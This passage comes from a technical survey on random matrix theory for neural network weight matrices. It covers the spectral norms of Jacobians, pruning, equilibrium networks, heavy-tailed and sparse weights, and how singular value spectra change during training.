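The calculation assumes that the weights are freely independent of the matrices D, but which units are active depends on the weights of earlier layers. Researchers had tested this assumption only in experiments until Yang proved it for randomly initialised networks of any standard architecture as the width tends to infinity. The proof does not cover trained weights.

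Counting paths doesn't work here because the slopes depend on the weights through a nonlinear function, so the trace no longer expands into products of independent entries. Yang instead follows what happens to a random vector v as the matrices act on it. For example, let W be an n × n matrix with independent normal entries of mean 0 and variance 1/n, and let v have independent standard normal coordinates. In a wide layer, WᵀWv behaves like v + s, where s is another standard normal vector, independent of v. The average squared coordinate of WᵀWv is therefore 1 + 1 = 2, which is the second moment of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution for a square matrix. Continuing this way gives all the moments, and so a new proof of the Marchenko-Pastur law.

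Like that law, Yang's theorem leaves open whether a few singular values lie above the edge.

### Pruned and correlated weights

A theorem about the norm itself is the main result of Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*. They fix the depth and compare two ReLU networks, one with independent normal weights of variance 2/n and one with other weights of the same variance and mean zero. The ratio of their Jacobian norms tends to 1 in probability if the matrices of different layers are independent and the second network meets one of two conditions:

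- Its weights are all independent, and the root-mean-square size of the largest one, multiplied by log⁴n, tends to zero.
- Its weights are normal, and the correlation between any two weights in a matrix is much smaller than n^(−3/2)/log n.

A fixed distribution, scaled to variance 2/n, meets the first condition if it has a finite moment of order slightly above four. This is close to the Bai-Yin theorem's requirement of a finite fourth moment.

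The proof replaces one weight matrix at a time. With the other layers fixed, it compares ‖UXV‖ with ‖UGV‖, where X is the old matrix, G is its Gaussian replacement, and U and V contain everything after and before it. The error is proportional to ‖U‖·‖V‖, which the proof bounds using the product bound. This gives a factor of Kᴸ⁻¹, where K bounds the norm of each layer. Since K must exceed 2√2, the factor is above 11,000 for ten layers. It doesn't matter as n grows with L fixed, but the theorem can't describe a network whose depth grows too.

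The theorem also treats the active units as independent coin flips, unrelated to the weights. In a network with 30 layers of width 100, Dadoun and colleagues found no sign of dependence between units, or between weights and units. Yang's result supports the assumption for the distribution of singular values, but neither result proves that the largest singular value of an actual ReLU Jacobian behaves the same way. (Dadoun and colleagues also quote growth proportional to L for the norm, but by the calculation above that is the growth of the squared norm.)

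The theorem is useful for pruning, which sets some weights to zero to save memory and computation. Random pruning that keeps a share q of the weights multiplies their variance by q and the Jacobian's norm by q^(L/2). Keeping 10% of the weights in a ten-layer network therefore shrinks the norm by a factor of 100,000. Multiplying the surviving weights by 1/√q restores the original limit.

Another common pruning method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values. The largest 10% of normally distributed weights hold about 44% of the total sum of squares, so the correction factor is about 1.51. Using the factor for random pruning, 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.16, would make the Jacobian about 2.1 times too large at every layer, or about 1,600 times too large over ten layers.

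For random pruning, the proof requires q to be much larger than log⁹n/n. That expression stays above 1 until the width exceeds 10¹³, so the proof gives no limit on how much one can prune a real network. In experiments at width 256, the rescaled Jacobian stayed stable until pruning removed about 99% of the weights, and rescaling made the pruned networks much easier to train.

Dadoun and colleagues also added one small random number to all the weights of each matrix, which correlates every pair of weights in it. At width 256, a correlation of about 0.00006 left the Jacobian's norm close to its value for independent weights up to a depth of about 40.

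### When depth grows along with width

When a network's depth is not small compared with its width, the order of the limits matters. Suppose a linear network has width n, depth L and normal weights of variance 1/n, and that L and n grow together so that L/n tends to t. The logarithm of the factor by which the network multiplies the squared length of an input then tends to a normal variable with mean −t and variance 2t. If the width goes to infinity first, t is 0 and the length doesn't change. If there are as many layers as units per layer, t is 1 and the median squared length falls to 37% of its original value. The average over random draws of the weights still doesn't change, because a few draws produce very large outputs.

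Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, start from this regime and then let the number of inputs p grow as well. If the inputs are perpendicular and have equal length, the spread of the singular values depends on the single quantity

τ = L·p/n.

In the limit, the squared singular values follow a fixed distribution called the free log-normal law. Li and colleagues give its edges as the values of e^(τw)·(1 + 1/w) at w = (−1 ± √(1 + 4/τ))/2. For small τ the law resembles a reweighted Marchenko-Pastur distribution.

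Their simulation used five layers of width 10,000 and 200 inputs, so τ = 0.1. The edges are then at 0.50 and 1.80, and the network stretches combinations of these inputs by factors between about 0.71 and 1.34. The product bound for the same network is about 18. If p is much smaller than n/L, all the factors stay close to 1. Similarly, Dirksen and colleagues found that in ReLU networks without biases, the map from the input to the last hidden layer has a bounded Lipschitz constant at any depth if the width is large enough.

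The theorem of Li and colleagues takes its limits one after the other, so it doesn't prove the same result for depth, width and number of inputs growing at once.

Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, study the opposite limit, where the depth L grows and the width stays fixed. They use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. As L grows, the logarithm of the signal's length divided by L tends to a constant λ, called the Lyapunov exponent. The signal vanishes exponentially if λ is negative and explodes if it is positive. The logarithm fluctuates around this trend by an amount of order √L.

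He initialisation, adjusted for the leaky ReLU, keeps the average squared length constant but gives a negative λ. For α = 0.1, λ is about −0.085 at width 16, −0.010 at width 128 and −0.001 at width 1,024. Over 100 layers, a typical signal therefore shrinks to about 0.02% of its length at width 16, to 37% at width 128 and to 90% at width 1,024. With α = 1 the leaky ReLU is the identity function, and the formula of Kogler and colleagues gives λ ≈ −1/(2n). This agrees with the linear calculation above, where the logarithm of the squared length falls by an average of 1/n per layer.

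They propose choosing the variance so that λ is exactly zero. This made successful training much more likely in networks of width 10 with 100 layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The theorem fails for the ordinary ReLU because a layer of n units sends its input to zero with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and in an infinitely deep network this eventually happens.

### One layer repeated for ever

An equilibrium network, or deep equilibrium model, has a single hidden layer that it applies again and again to its own output. It stops when the output z no longer changes, so that

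z = φ(Wz + Ux),

where x is the input and U is a second weight matrix. The network is well defined only if this equation has exactly one solution.

If the slope of φ is at most 1, the layer multiplies the distance between any two vectors by at most ‖W‖. If ‖W‖ is also below 1, then by the contraction mapping theorem, repeated application converges to the same solution from every starting point. When the iteration starts from zero, its distance to the solution after k steps is at most ‖W‖ᵏ/(1 − ‖W‖) times the length of the first step.

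If the entries of W have variance σ²/n and a finite fourth moment, ‖W‖ tends to 2σ by the Bai-Yin theorem. The condition is therefore σ < ½. For normal weights at width 1,024 and σ = 0.45, the probability that ‖W‖ reaches 1 is at most about 1 in 100 billion by the finite-width bound.

With the looser bound of 3σ, which was good enough for the kernel proofs, the same argument would cover only σ < ⅓.

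The condition σ < ½ is stricter than necessary if φ is the identity. The iteration then converges from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Bordenave and colleagues proved that the spectral radius tends to σ, so σ < 1 is enough.

For σ between ½ and 1, a single step can increase distances, but enough steps together reduce them. As the width grows, the norm of Wᵏ has the same limit as the norm of a product of k independent matrices, which is

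σᵏ·√((k+1)^(k+1)/kᵏ).

For σ = 0.8, this is 1.60 after one step, 1.66 after two and 1.43 after four. It first falls below 1 at seven steps and is about 0.09 after twenty, because the exponential decay of σᵏ eventually outweighs the growth of order √k.

This argument fails for a nonlinear φ because the set of active units can change from step to step. For example, the matrix with rows (2, −2) and (2, −2) has norm 4, but its square is zero, so its spectral radius is zero. If φ is the ReLU and Ux = (−1, −3), then z = (0, 0) and z = (1, 0) are both solutions. At z = (1, 0), the ReLU receives (1, −1) and returns (1, 0). The second unit is inactive, so only the 2 in the top-left corner still acts on the first unit, without the second unit's contribution to cancel it.

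For a random ReLU layer, σ < ½ is sufficient for a unique fixed point but may be far from necessary. If half the units were active, chosen independently of W, the spectral radius of the layer's Jacobian would be near σ/√2, and small disturbances would die out for any σ below about 1.41. But this heuristic applies to typical states, and a proof of uniqueness has to cover every pair of states.

### Very wide equilibrium networks

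At fixed depth, the output of a very wide random network behaves like a Gaussian process, meaning its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Wide Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, prove the same for equilibrium networks with normal weights and a φ whose slope is at most 1.

For a fixed number of steps, the covariance follows from a recursion. Let Σ(x, x′) be the covariance that Wz contributes at two inputs x and x′ after some number of steps. The next step replaces it by

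σ²·E[φ(u)φ(u′)],

where u and u′ are jointly normal, with covariance equal to Σ(x, x′) plus the contribution of Ux. The recursion would be the same if each step used a fresh random matrix, so reusing W makes no difference in this limit.

However, the recursion assumes infinite width and a finite number of steps, while an equilibrium network has finite width and takes infinitely many steps. In ordinary deep networks, the result can depend on whether width or depth goes to infinity first, and the output can have heavy tails if depth does.

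Gao and colleagues use the norm bound to exchange the limits. If ‖W‖ ≤ γ < 1 and U is suitably scaled, the average product of the hidden values at two inputs after k steps differs from its equilibrium value by at most 2γᵏ/(1 − γ)². This bound doesn't depend on the width, so they can choose a k that makes the error as small as they want, apply the fixed-depth result for that k, and then let k grow.

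Their theorem requires 2√2·σ < 1, or σ below about 0.354. They give the limit of the norm for σ = 1 as √2 instead of 2, but the theorem still holds because their condition implies 2σ < 1. With the correct constant, the contraction argument works for all σ < ½ and guarantees much faster convergence. For σ = 0.318, their γ is 0.9, and the error bound falls below 0.01 after 94 steps. With γ = 2σ = 0.636, it does so after 17 steps. In their experiments, the iteration converged in about 25 steps at every width they tried.

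They then drew 10,000 networks of width 1,000 with φ = tanh, and a standard statistical test couldn't distinguish the outputs from samples of a normal distribution. The error in the covariance fell roughly as 1/n as the width n grew. On handwritten digits, the limiting Gaussian process predicted more accurately than trained equilibrium networks, although the gap narrowed as the networks became wider.

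Gao and colleagues also show that, if φ is not a polynomial, the limiting covariance matrix for any distinct inputs of length 1 has only positive eigenvalues. The kernel proofs assumed a similar property, but this theorem covers only networks at initialisation.

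## What changes when the weights are not independent Gaussians?

Many proofs about wide networks assume normally distributed weights, but software often draws weights from a uniform distribution, and some networks start with weights that are mostly zero, heavy-tailed or orthogonal. The norm bound holds if the weights are independent with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, and several results about whole networks need little more.

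### The Jacobian with general weights

The singular values of a deep network's Jacobian measure how much the network stretches small changes in its input. Pastur and Slavin (2020), in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, show that for any independent, identically distributed weights with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, the distribution of these singular values at fixed depth converges with probability one to the same limit as for normal weights of equal variance. The limit also depends on the activation function φ and the distribution of the biases.

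The proof adds one layer at a time. Let R = JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the layers so far, and let S be the square root of R. If the next layer has weights X/√n, with entries of variance 1, the new squared singular values are the eigenvalues of

(1/n)·S Xᵀ K X S = Σ Kⱼ yⱼyⱼᵀ, with yⱼ = S xⱼ/√n.

Here xⱼ is the j-th row of X, and K is a diagonal matrix whose entry Kⱼ is the squared slope of φ at unit j. The difficulty is that Kⱼ depends on xⱼ, because a unit's weights determine its input and therefore the slope of φ there.

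Pastur and Slavin remove one unit from the sum. The remaining matrix is independent of xⱼ, because it involves only the other rows of X, their biases and the earlier layers. Restoring the unit changes the Stieltjes transform by an amount that depends on Kⱼ and on quadratic forms such as yⱼᵀGyⱼ, where the matrix G comes from the other units. The variance of such a form is at most (m₄ + 1)/n² times a trace of order n, where m₄ is the fourth moment of an entry of X. Here m₄ appears because the form contains squared weights, and the variance of a squared weight is m₄ − 1. As n grows, the form therefore becomes nearly the same for every typical row, and the dependence between xⱼ and Kⱼ doesn't affect the limit. By the central limit theorem, the unit's input is close to normal, apart from its bias, so the distribution of Kⱼ has the same limit as for normal weights.

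The proof also uses the fourth moment between layers, because it can add a layer only if the average squared eigenvalue of R stays bounded. By the Bai-Yin theorem, ‖X‖ is eventually below C√n for any C above 2, so after l layers this average is at most (CΦ)^(4l), where Φ bounds the slope of φ. The norm bound is stronger than this step requires, since it controls every eigenvalue and not just an average. Pastur and Slavin believe their theorem holds without the fourth-moment condition, as the Marchenko-Pastur law does.

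The theorem requires the activation function φ and its derivative to be bounded, which excludes the ReLU. For activation functions that grow polynomially, the weights need more finite moments, and the number can increase with depth. The simulations that confirm the limiting curve use Gaussian weights, so they do not test the extension to other distributions. The theorem also does not determine whether a few singular values lie above the edge. Dadoun and colleagues address this question for ReLU networks under a slightly stronger moment condition.

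### Ternary weights with the same kernel

If only the variance of the weights matters in the limit, a network could use weights that take less memory. Gu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *"Lossless" Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, replace normal weights by

0 with probability ε, and ±1/√(1 − ε) with probability (1 − ε)/2 each.

These weights have mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment 1/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.9, nine weights in ten are zero and the others are about ±3.16. The fourth moment is then 10, compared with 3 for standard normal weights.

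The theorem concerns two matrices of the infinitely wide network, the NTK and the conjugate kernel. The conjugate kernel contains the inner products of the hidden features at different training examples. The data come from a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class, and the number of examples grows in proportion to their dimension. The weights are independent with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. The activation φ is smooth on average and shifted so that its mean output is zero.

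Under these conditions, the spectral norm of the difference between the conjugate kernel and the matrix

α₁XᵀX + VAVᵀ + cI

tends to zero with probability one. The columns of X are now the training examples. V contains the class labels and the fluctuations in the examples' lengths, and A contains the differences between the classes' covariances, weighted by two more numbers, α₂ and α₃. These numbers and c follow from φ and the data, layer by layer, and do not depend on the distribution of the weights. For example, each layer multiplies α₁ by the square of the average slope of φ. The same form holds for the NTK, with other coefficients.

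Experiments in the supplement to *"Lossless" Compression of Deep Neural Networks* show how the coefficients affect classification accuracy. When φ is the identity, α₂ and α₃ are zero, so the kernel does not reflect differences in covariance. Such a network distinguished handwritten sixes from eights with 98.1% accuracy, but reached only 50.5% on two synthetic classes with equal means and different covariances. When φ is the absolute value, α₁ is zero, and accuracy was 57.1% on the digits and 93.0% on the synthetic classes.

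To compress a network, Gu and colleagues compute its coefficients at each layer. They then choose a step function that gives the same coefficients, so the activations take only a few values, and draw new ternary weights at random. The method therefore preserves the kernel of a random network but not the features an existing network has learned.

In tests on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 features from a larger network, they set up to 90% of the weights to zero and report using up to 1,000 times less memory with little loss of accuracy. Setting 80% of the weights to zero without matching the kernel worked much worse. At equal width, the sparse weights alone cannot explain the factor of 1,000. A weight that is zero 90% of the time and otherwise has a random sign carries about 0.57 bits of information, so storing it takes about 1/56 of the memory of a 32-bit number. The comparison also varies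 the layer widths, and the saving depends on how one counts memory.

The theorem's proof starts from the recursion for the infinite-width kernel, which requires only that each unit's input become normally distributed. The proof never uses the norm of a weight matrix, although the theorem assumes a finite fourth moment.

### How quickly the output becomes Gaussian

The output of a wide random network at a fixed set of inputs is close to jointly normal. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, quotes Hanin's theorem that such networks converge to a Gaussian process when the weights are independent and have finite moments of every order. The moment condition excludes all weights with power-law tails, even those that meet the conditions of the Bai-Yin theorem.

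Two recent papers require fewer finite moments and also bound the distance from the Gaussian limit at finite width, but their assumptions and convergence rates differ sharply. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2026) requires weights with a finite moment of order slightly above four, and only a finite third moment in the last layer. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the largest difference between the average of a 1-Lipschitz function over the network's outputs and its average under the Gaussian limit.

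Balasubramanian and Ross's bound is of order n^(−1/6) for one hidden layer of width n. For two hidden layers, the exponent is close to −1/36 if all moments are finite, so halving the bound requires about 70 billion times the width. The exponent is −1/90 if only six moments are finite, and tends to zero as the number of finite moments falls to four. They expect the best possible rate to be about n^(−1/2), and attribute much of the loss to a smoothing step that the proof repeats at every layer.

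Celli obtains the rate n^(−1/2) at any fixed depth, but with L hidden layers the weights need a finite moment of order 5·2^(L+1), which is the 20th moment for one hidden layer and the 40th for two. Uniform and normal weights meet this condition, but weights with the tail t⁻⁵ do not. The result covers a single input, and several inputs require twice as many moments and further conditions on φ. The constant is explicit, but for one hidden layer it includes a factor of about 7 million, so the bound is too large to be a useful error estimate at ordinary widths.

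These moment conditions serve a different purpose from the one in the Bai-Yin theorem. A unit's input is a weighted sum over many units, and one very large weight affects only one such sum, but the matrix's spectral norm is at least as large as that weight's magnitude. A network's output can therefore look Gaussian at a few fixed inputs even if the spectral norms of its weight matrices grow without bound as width increases.

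### A nonzero mean

If the weights have variance 1 and mean μ, the matrix is the sum of a mean-zero matrix and a matrix with μ in every position. The second matrix has norm μ√(mn), or μ√m after division by √n. At width 1,024 and μ = 0.1, the second norm is 3.2 after this division, which is above the bulk edge of 2.

The norm of the whole matrix is less than the sum of the norms of its two parts. For a square layer, let θ = μ√n. The layer maps the unit vector with equal coordinates to the sum of a vector of length θ and a nearly perpendicular random vector of length about 1, so the normalised norm is at least about √(θ² + 1), or 3.35 in the example. The best input gives a slightly longer output. In the limit, the normalised norm is θ + 1/θ if θ is greater than 1, which gives 3.51 in the example, and 2 otherwise.

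A mean of 0.1 has almost no effect on the spectral norm below width 100, but raises it to about 6.6 at width 4,096. To have almost no effect, the mean has to stay below 1/√n, which is about 0.03 at width 1,024. Sampling error is far smaller, because the average of n² independent weights with mean zero is typically about 1/n.

Non-negative weights badly violate the zero-mean condition. Weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 1.73 standard deviations, so at width 1,024 the normalised norm is about 55 standard deviations.

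In a ReLU network, ordinary signals have a large component along the affected direction, the vector with equal coordinates, because ReLU outputs are never negative. If the inputs to the ReLU are standard normal, its outputs average 0.40 and have a root-mean-square size of 0.71. With μ = 0.1 and width 1,024, the mean of the weights shifts every unit in the next layer by about 1.28, while the random part of the weights contributes only about 0.71. All the units therefore receive largely the same signal, even though the Marchenko-Pastur law still holds for the weight matrix.

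### Heavy tails

For weights whose tail probability decays like t^(−α) with α between 2 and 4, the Marchenko-Pastur law holds, but the normalised norm grows like n^(2/α − 1/2). If α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the law no longer holds.

The standard examples with infinite variance are the α-stable distributions, which include the Cauchy distribution at α = 1. A sum of n independent copies, divided by n^(1/α), has the same distribution as one copy, so n^(1/α) replaces √n in the scaling of the weights. The largest of the n² entries is of order n^(2/α) before scaling, and the norm of the scaled matrix grows like n^(1/α), which for Cauchy weights is proportional to the width.

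Pastur and Slavin simulated networks with Cauchy weights and biases. When the activation φ was the identity, the density of the Jacobian's squared singular values λ fell as λ^(−1.25) over a wide range for two layers, and as λ^(−1.05) for eight. In the two-layer case, raising a threshold 10,000-fold within that range reduces the share of squared singular values above it only about tenfold.

A bounded activation function limits the effect of heavy-tailed weights on the eigenvalues. *Global Law of Conjugate Kernel Random Matrices with Heavy-Tailed Weights* (Guionnet and Piccolo, 2025) studies the matrix YYᵀ, where Y = f(WX)/√m, W has heavy-tailed entries, X holds m examples with light-tailed entries, and the activation f is smooth, odd and bounded. As the dimensions grow in proportion, every moment of the eigenvalue distribution converges to a finite limit. For α-stable weights and normal data,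 the distribution itself also converges.

The limit differs from the one for light-tailed weights because the units are no longer nearly independent. If two units both have a large weight on the same input coordinate, that coordinate strongly influences both outputs for every example, however wide the layer is. No single coordinate has that much influence when the weights are light-tailed. Guionnet and Piccolo conjecture that the limiting distribution has no upper end. If so, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel has no fixed bound as the network widens, even though every moment is finite when f is bounded.

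The spectral norm can also exaggerate the instability of heavy-tailed networks. In *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025) study networks that repeatedly apply x → tanh(Wx). The entries of the N×N matrix W are α-stable with scale g/N^(1/α), where g is the gain. They study heavy-tailed weights because measured connection strengths between neurons have heavy tails. At finite N, they find a sharp threshold g* below which activity dies out, whereas earlier theory for infinite networks predicted that activity near zero grows into chaos however small g is.

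They derive the threshold under the simplifying assumption that the network draws new weights at every step. Near zero, tanh is almost the identity, so each coordinate of the new state is α-stable, with scale g times

((1/N) Σ |xⱼ|^α)^(1/α).

Activity dies out if the logarithm of this scale decreases on average. For normal weights, the average inside the bracket converges to a constant. For α below 2, |x|^α has an infinite mean and the average over N coordinates grows like log N, so the threshold falls like 1/(log N)^(1/α). For Cauchy weights, the threshold roughly halves as N grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

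The contraction argument for equilibrium networks would require ‖W‖ < 1. For Cauchy weights at N = 1,000, the largest entry is typically about 640g, so g would have to be below about 0.0016. The actual threshold is near 0.2 according to the formula of Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz, about a hundred times higher. One enormous weight amplifies a single coordinate, but the resulting activity has to return to that coordinate before the same weight can amplify it again.

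In simulations with fixed weights, the threshold varied between draws but stayed near the predicted value. Networks with heavier-tailed weights moved into chaos more gradually as g increased, and their activity near the threshold occupied fewer dimensions.

### Sparse weights

Suppose each weight is nonzero with probability q, independently of the others, and the nonzero weights are random signs scaled so that each weight has variance 1. The fourth moment is then 1/q. If q stays fixed as the layer widens, the Bai-Yin theorem applies and the normalised norm of a square layer tends to 2.

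If instead the average number of nonzero weights per row, d = qn, stays fixed, the norm grows roughly like √(log n / log log n), as in Seginer's example, where d = 1.

A row with an unusually large squared length acts like a direction in which the layer stretches its output more than in others. If the row's squared length is r times the average, the formula for such a direction gives an outlying singular value of r/√(r − 1) when r exceeds 2, and no outlier otherwise. This suggests that the norm stays near 2 if no row or column has more than 2d nonzero weights.

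The probability that a given row has more than 2d is at most about exp(−0.386d), and a square layer has 2n rows and columns. The expected number of overfull ones is therefore below 1 if

d > 2.6·log(2n).

At width 1,024, this is about 20 nonzero weights per row, or 2%. With 90% zeros, the ternary weights of Gu and colleagues have about 102 nonzero weights per row at that width, well within the safe range.

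Even when the bound fails, the norm grows slowly with width. With d = 3, the fullest row has about 10 or 11 nonzero weights at width 1,024, which gives a norm of about 2.2. At width one million, the fullest row has about 15, and the norm is about 2.5.

The Marchenko-Pastur law also fails for fixed d. With d = 3, about 5% of the rows contain only zeros, so at least that share of the singular values is exactly zero, whereas the law for a square matrix has no point mass at zero. Guionnet and Piccolo note that the limiting distributions of the corresponding symmetric matrices have no upper bound. If d grows with n but more slowly than log n, the law holds but the norm bound still fails.

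The spectral norm of a sparse random matrix grows with width because the nonzero weights are placed at random, not because there are few of them. A matrix's spectral norm is at most the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum of the entries' absolute values. If every row and column has exactly d nonzero entries of size 1/√d, both sums are √d, so the norm is at most √d at every width (1.73 for d = 3).

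### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values equal 1. Orthogonal initialisation draws a random orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a chosen constant, so the spectral norm equals that constant exactly.

In a wide layer, a single entry of a random orthogonal matrix is hard to distinguish from a normal weight of variance 1/n, and the Frobenius norm is about √n in both cases. But the rows of the orthogonal matrix are exactly perpendicular, while independent rows are only nearly so, and removing those small overlaps reduces the spectral norm from 2 to 1. The Marchenko-Pastur law fails because the entries are dependent, and the singular values all equal 1 instead of spreading out between 0 and 2.

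For an equilibrium network with orthogonal weights scaled to variance σ²/n, the contraction argument works for all σ below 1, twice the range for independent weights. Without the activation function φ, a product of any number of orthogonal layers has spectral norm 1, compared with 5.34 for ten layers of independent weights.

Much of this advantage disappears in a ReLU network, where the weights need the same extra factor of √2 as in He initialisation. If the active units behave as though they were free of the weights, the S-transform calculation gives the squared norm of the Jacobian of L layers as the smallest value, over z > 0, of

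((1 + z)/z) · ((1 + 2z)/(1 + z))ᴸ.

For L greater than 2, the minimum is at z = 1/(L − 2). The norm for ten layers is then about 5.1, compared with 7.4 for independent weights under He initialisation. For large L, the norm is close to √(eL) with orthogonal weights and √(2eL) with independent weights, so orthogonal weights reduce it by a factor of √2, but it still grows with depth.

The table summarises the cases for a square layer of width n. The weights have variance 1/n, or mean square 1/n if they are orthogonal, except where the variance is infinite. In the second row, their mean is μ/√n.

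| Weights | Does the Marchenko-Pastur law hold? | Does the norm bound hold? | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, mean zero, finite fourth moment | Yes | Yes | Tends to 2 |
| The same with a fixed μ ≠ 0 | Yes | No | Grows like \|μ\|√n |
| Tail t^(−α), 2 < α < 4 | Yes | No | Grows like n^(2/α − 1/2) |
| α-stable, α < 2, scaled by n^(−1/α) | No | No | Grows like n^(1/α) |
| Sparse, fixed share of nonzero weights | Yes | Yes | Tends to 2 |
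| Sparse, fixed average number per row, random positions | No | No | Grows like √(log n / log log n) |
| Orthogonal | No | Yes | Exactly 1 |

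## Does the bound survive training?

The Bai-Yin theorem stops applying to a weight matrix W after the first gradient step. The entries of W are independent before that step, but afterward they depend on each other and on the data. With one training example, the step replaces W by W − ηghᵀ, where η is the learning rate, h is the layer's input and g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The weight from input j to unit i changes by −ηgᵢhⱼ, so the changes to all the weights into unit i share the factor gᵢ. This factor depends on the example, its label and, through the network's error, every weight in W.

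The triangle inequality still holds. If W₀ is the initial matrix and Wₜ the matrix after t steps, then

‖Wₜ‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + ‖Wₜ − W₀‖,

and the last term is at most the sum of the norms of the individual updates. Conversely, ‖Wₜ‖ is at least ‖Wₜ − W₀‖ − ‖W₀‖. The normalised norm after training therefore stays bounded as the network widens exactly when the normalised norm of the accumulated change does. In the kernel regime that change vanishes with width. In a network that learns features, a single update can have a norm of the same order as ‖W₀‖, so the bound gets worse with every step.

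### When a low-rank change produces an outlier

The triangle inequality allows for the worst case, in which the change stretches the same direction as W₀ does. A change independent of W₀ adds much less. Let W be an n×n matrix with independent entries of variance 1, and add the rank-one matrix θ√n·uvᵀ, which has normalised norm θ, where u and v are random unit vectors independent of W. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves that the normalised norm of the sum tends to θ + 1/θ if θ is greater than 1, and to the bulk edge of 2 otherwise. This is the same formula as for weights with a nonzero mean.

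For θ = 0.5, the triangle inequality gives an upper bound of 2.5 on the norm, but the norm stays at 2 and no outlier appears. For θ = 3, the upper bound is 5, but the largest singular value settles at 3 + 1/3 ≈ 3.33 and all the others stay below about 2.

The threshold comes from a short calculation. For z above 2, let a(z) be the average of z/(z² − s²) over the normalised singular values s of W. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi reduce the search for an outlier to a 2×2 determinant. Because u and v are independent of W and of each other, the terms that mix them vanish in the limit, and z is an outlier exactly when a(z) = 1/θ. For the quarter-circle density of a square matrix,

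a(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2.

This function equals 1 at z = 2 and falls towards 0 as z grows, so it equals 1/θ at some z > 2 only if θ > 1. That z is θ + 1/θ. The argument relies on the Bai-Yin theorem to rule out outliers in W itself.

The same threshold applies to the singular vectors. The squared cosine of the angle between u and the matching singular vector of the sum tends to 1 − 1/θ² above the threshold and to 0 below it. For θ = 3 it is 0.89, so the outlier's singular vector is a good estimate of u. For θ = 0.5, the top singular vector is orthogonal to u in the limit.

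For a layer with aspect ratio γ and entries of variance 1/n, the threshold is γ^(1/4), and the outlier is at √((1 + θ²)(γ + θ²))/θ. If the layer has four times as many outputs as inputs, the threshold is 1.41. If the change has several perpendicular directions, each produces an outlier only if its own θ exceeds the threshold. Twenty directions with θ = 0.9 have a combined Frobenius norm of about 4, but they leave the spectral norm of a very wide square layer at 2.

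Gradient updates depend on W, so these formulas are only a guide to training. If an update with θ = 0.5 pointed exactly along the directions that W stretches most, it would raise the norm to 2.5, and there would be no threshold. An update with the opposite sign would leave the norm near 2, because the second-largest singular value is also near 2.

### What trained weight matrices look like

Martin and Mahoney began systematically comparing trained weights with the Marchenko-Pastur law in 2018. They found that smaller or older networks had a random-looking bulk of singular values with a few larger ones, while the most advanced networks of the time had a long-tailed spectrum, which they described by a power law. They sorted the spectra into five phases: a pure bulk, a bulk with values just beyond its edge, a bulk with clearly separate spikes, a bulk whose edge has decayed into a tail, and a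 fully heavy-tailed spectrum. A sixth phase, rank collapse, covers networks whose training has gone wrong.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, questioned the power laws. Their main example was a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10. In a 512 × 512 weight matrix of the trained network, most singular values still followed a Marchenko-Pastur curve, and a few lay beyond its upper edge. The spacings between neighbouring singular values also matched the prediction for random matrices. Using a standard estimator, they found no stable tail exponent in most of the networks they examined, and concluded that the tails are generally not power laws.

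The Marchenko-Pastur law has no free parameters for an untrained matrix, because the initialisation rule sets the variance. For trained matrices, Thamm and colleagues took the lower edge from the data and fitted the upper edge and the variance, so their fit is a less strict test of the law.

The training method can determine which kind of spectrum appears. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained the same network in four ways from the same initial weights. The network had 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,500 units, and it learned from 2,000 synthetic examples whose labels depended mainly on one direction β in the input space.

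| Training method | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all the data | 5 | Unchanged bulk | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | Unchanged bulk | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | Bulk and one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |

The linearised network, which is a kernel method, had a test error of 0.319. The two networks with unchanged spectra did worse than this, and the other two did better. The outlier's singular vector aligned with β. Wang and colleagues also varied the learning rate of stochastic gradient descent, training each network until its loss fell below 10⁻⁵. The outlier appeared only above a certain learning rate, and the alignment with β also strengthened above that rate. This resembles the threshold at θ = 1, although the theorem for independent changes doesn't cover this case.

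Wang and colleagues also prove that the bulk survives in a simpler setting, where gradient descent trains only the first layer and the hidden layer is wide enough relative to the number of inputs d. The total change in W then has a Frobenius norm of at most R√d, for some constant R. By the Hoffman-Wielandt inequality, a change of this size cannot alter the limiting histogram of singular values, but it could still move a single normalised one by about R. They state that their theorem cannot exclude outliers.

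A heavy tail does not guarantee good performance. One of their networks had a heavy-tailed weight spectrum after training but an R² score of −0.48, which is worse than always predicting the average label. In another experiment, where the labels depended on five directions, the network trained with Adam performed best, and the 100 leading singular directions of its weights captured those five. They argue that performance depends on whether the tail contains the right directions.

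Batch size alone can change the tail of the spectrum. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) trained MiniAlexNet, a small image classifier, to a training loss below 0.01 with different batch sizes. The spectra of its fully connected layer ranged across Martin and Mahoney's five phases.

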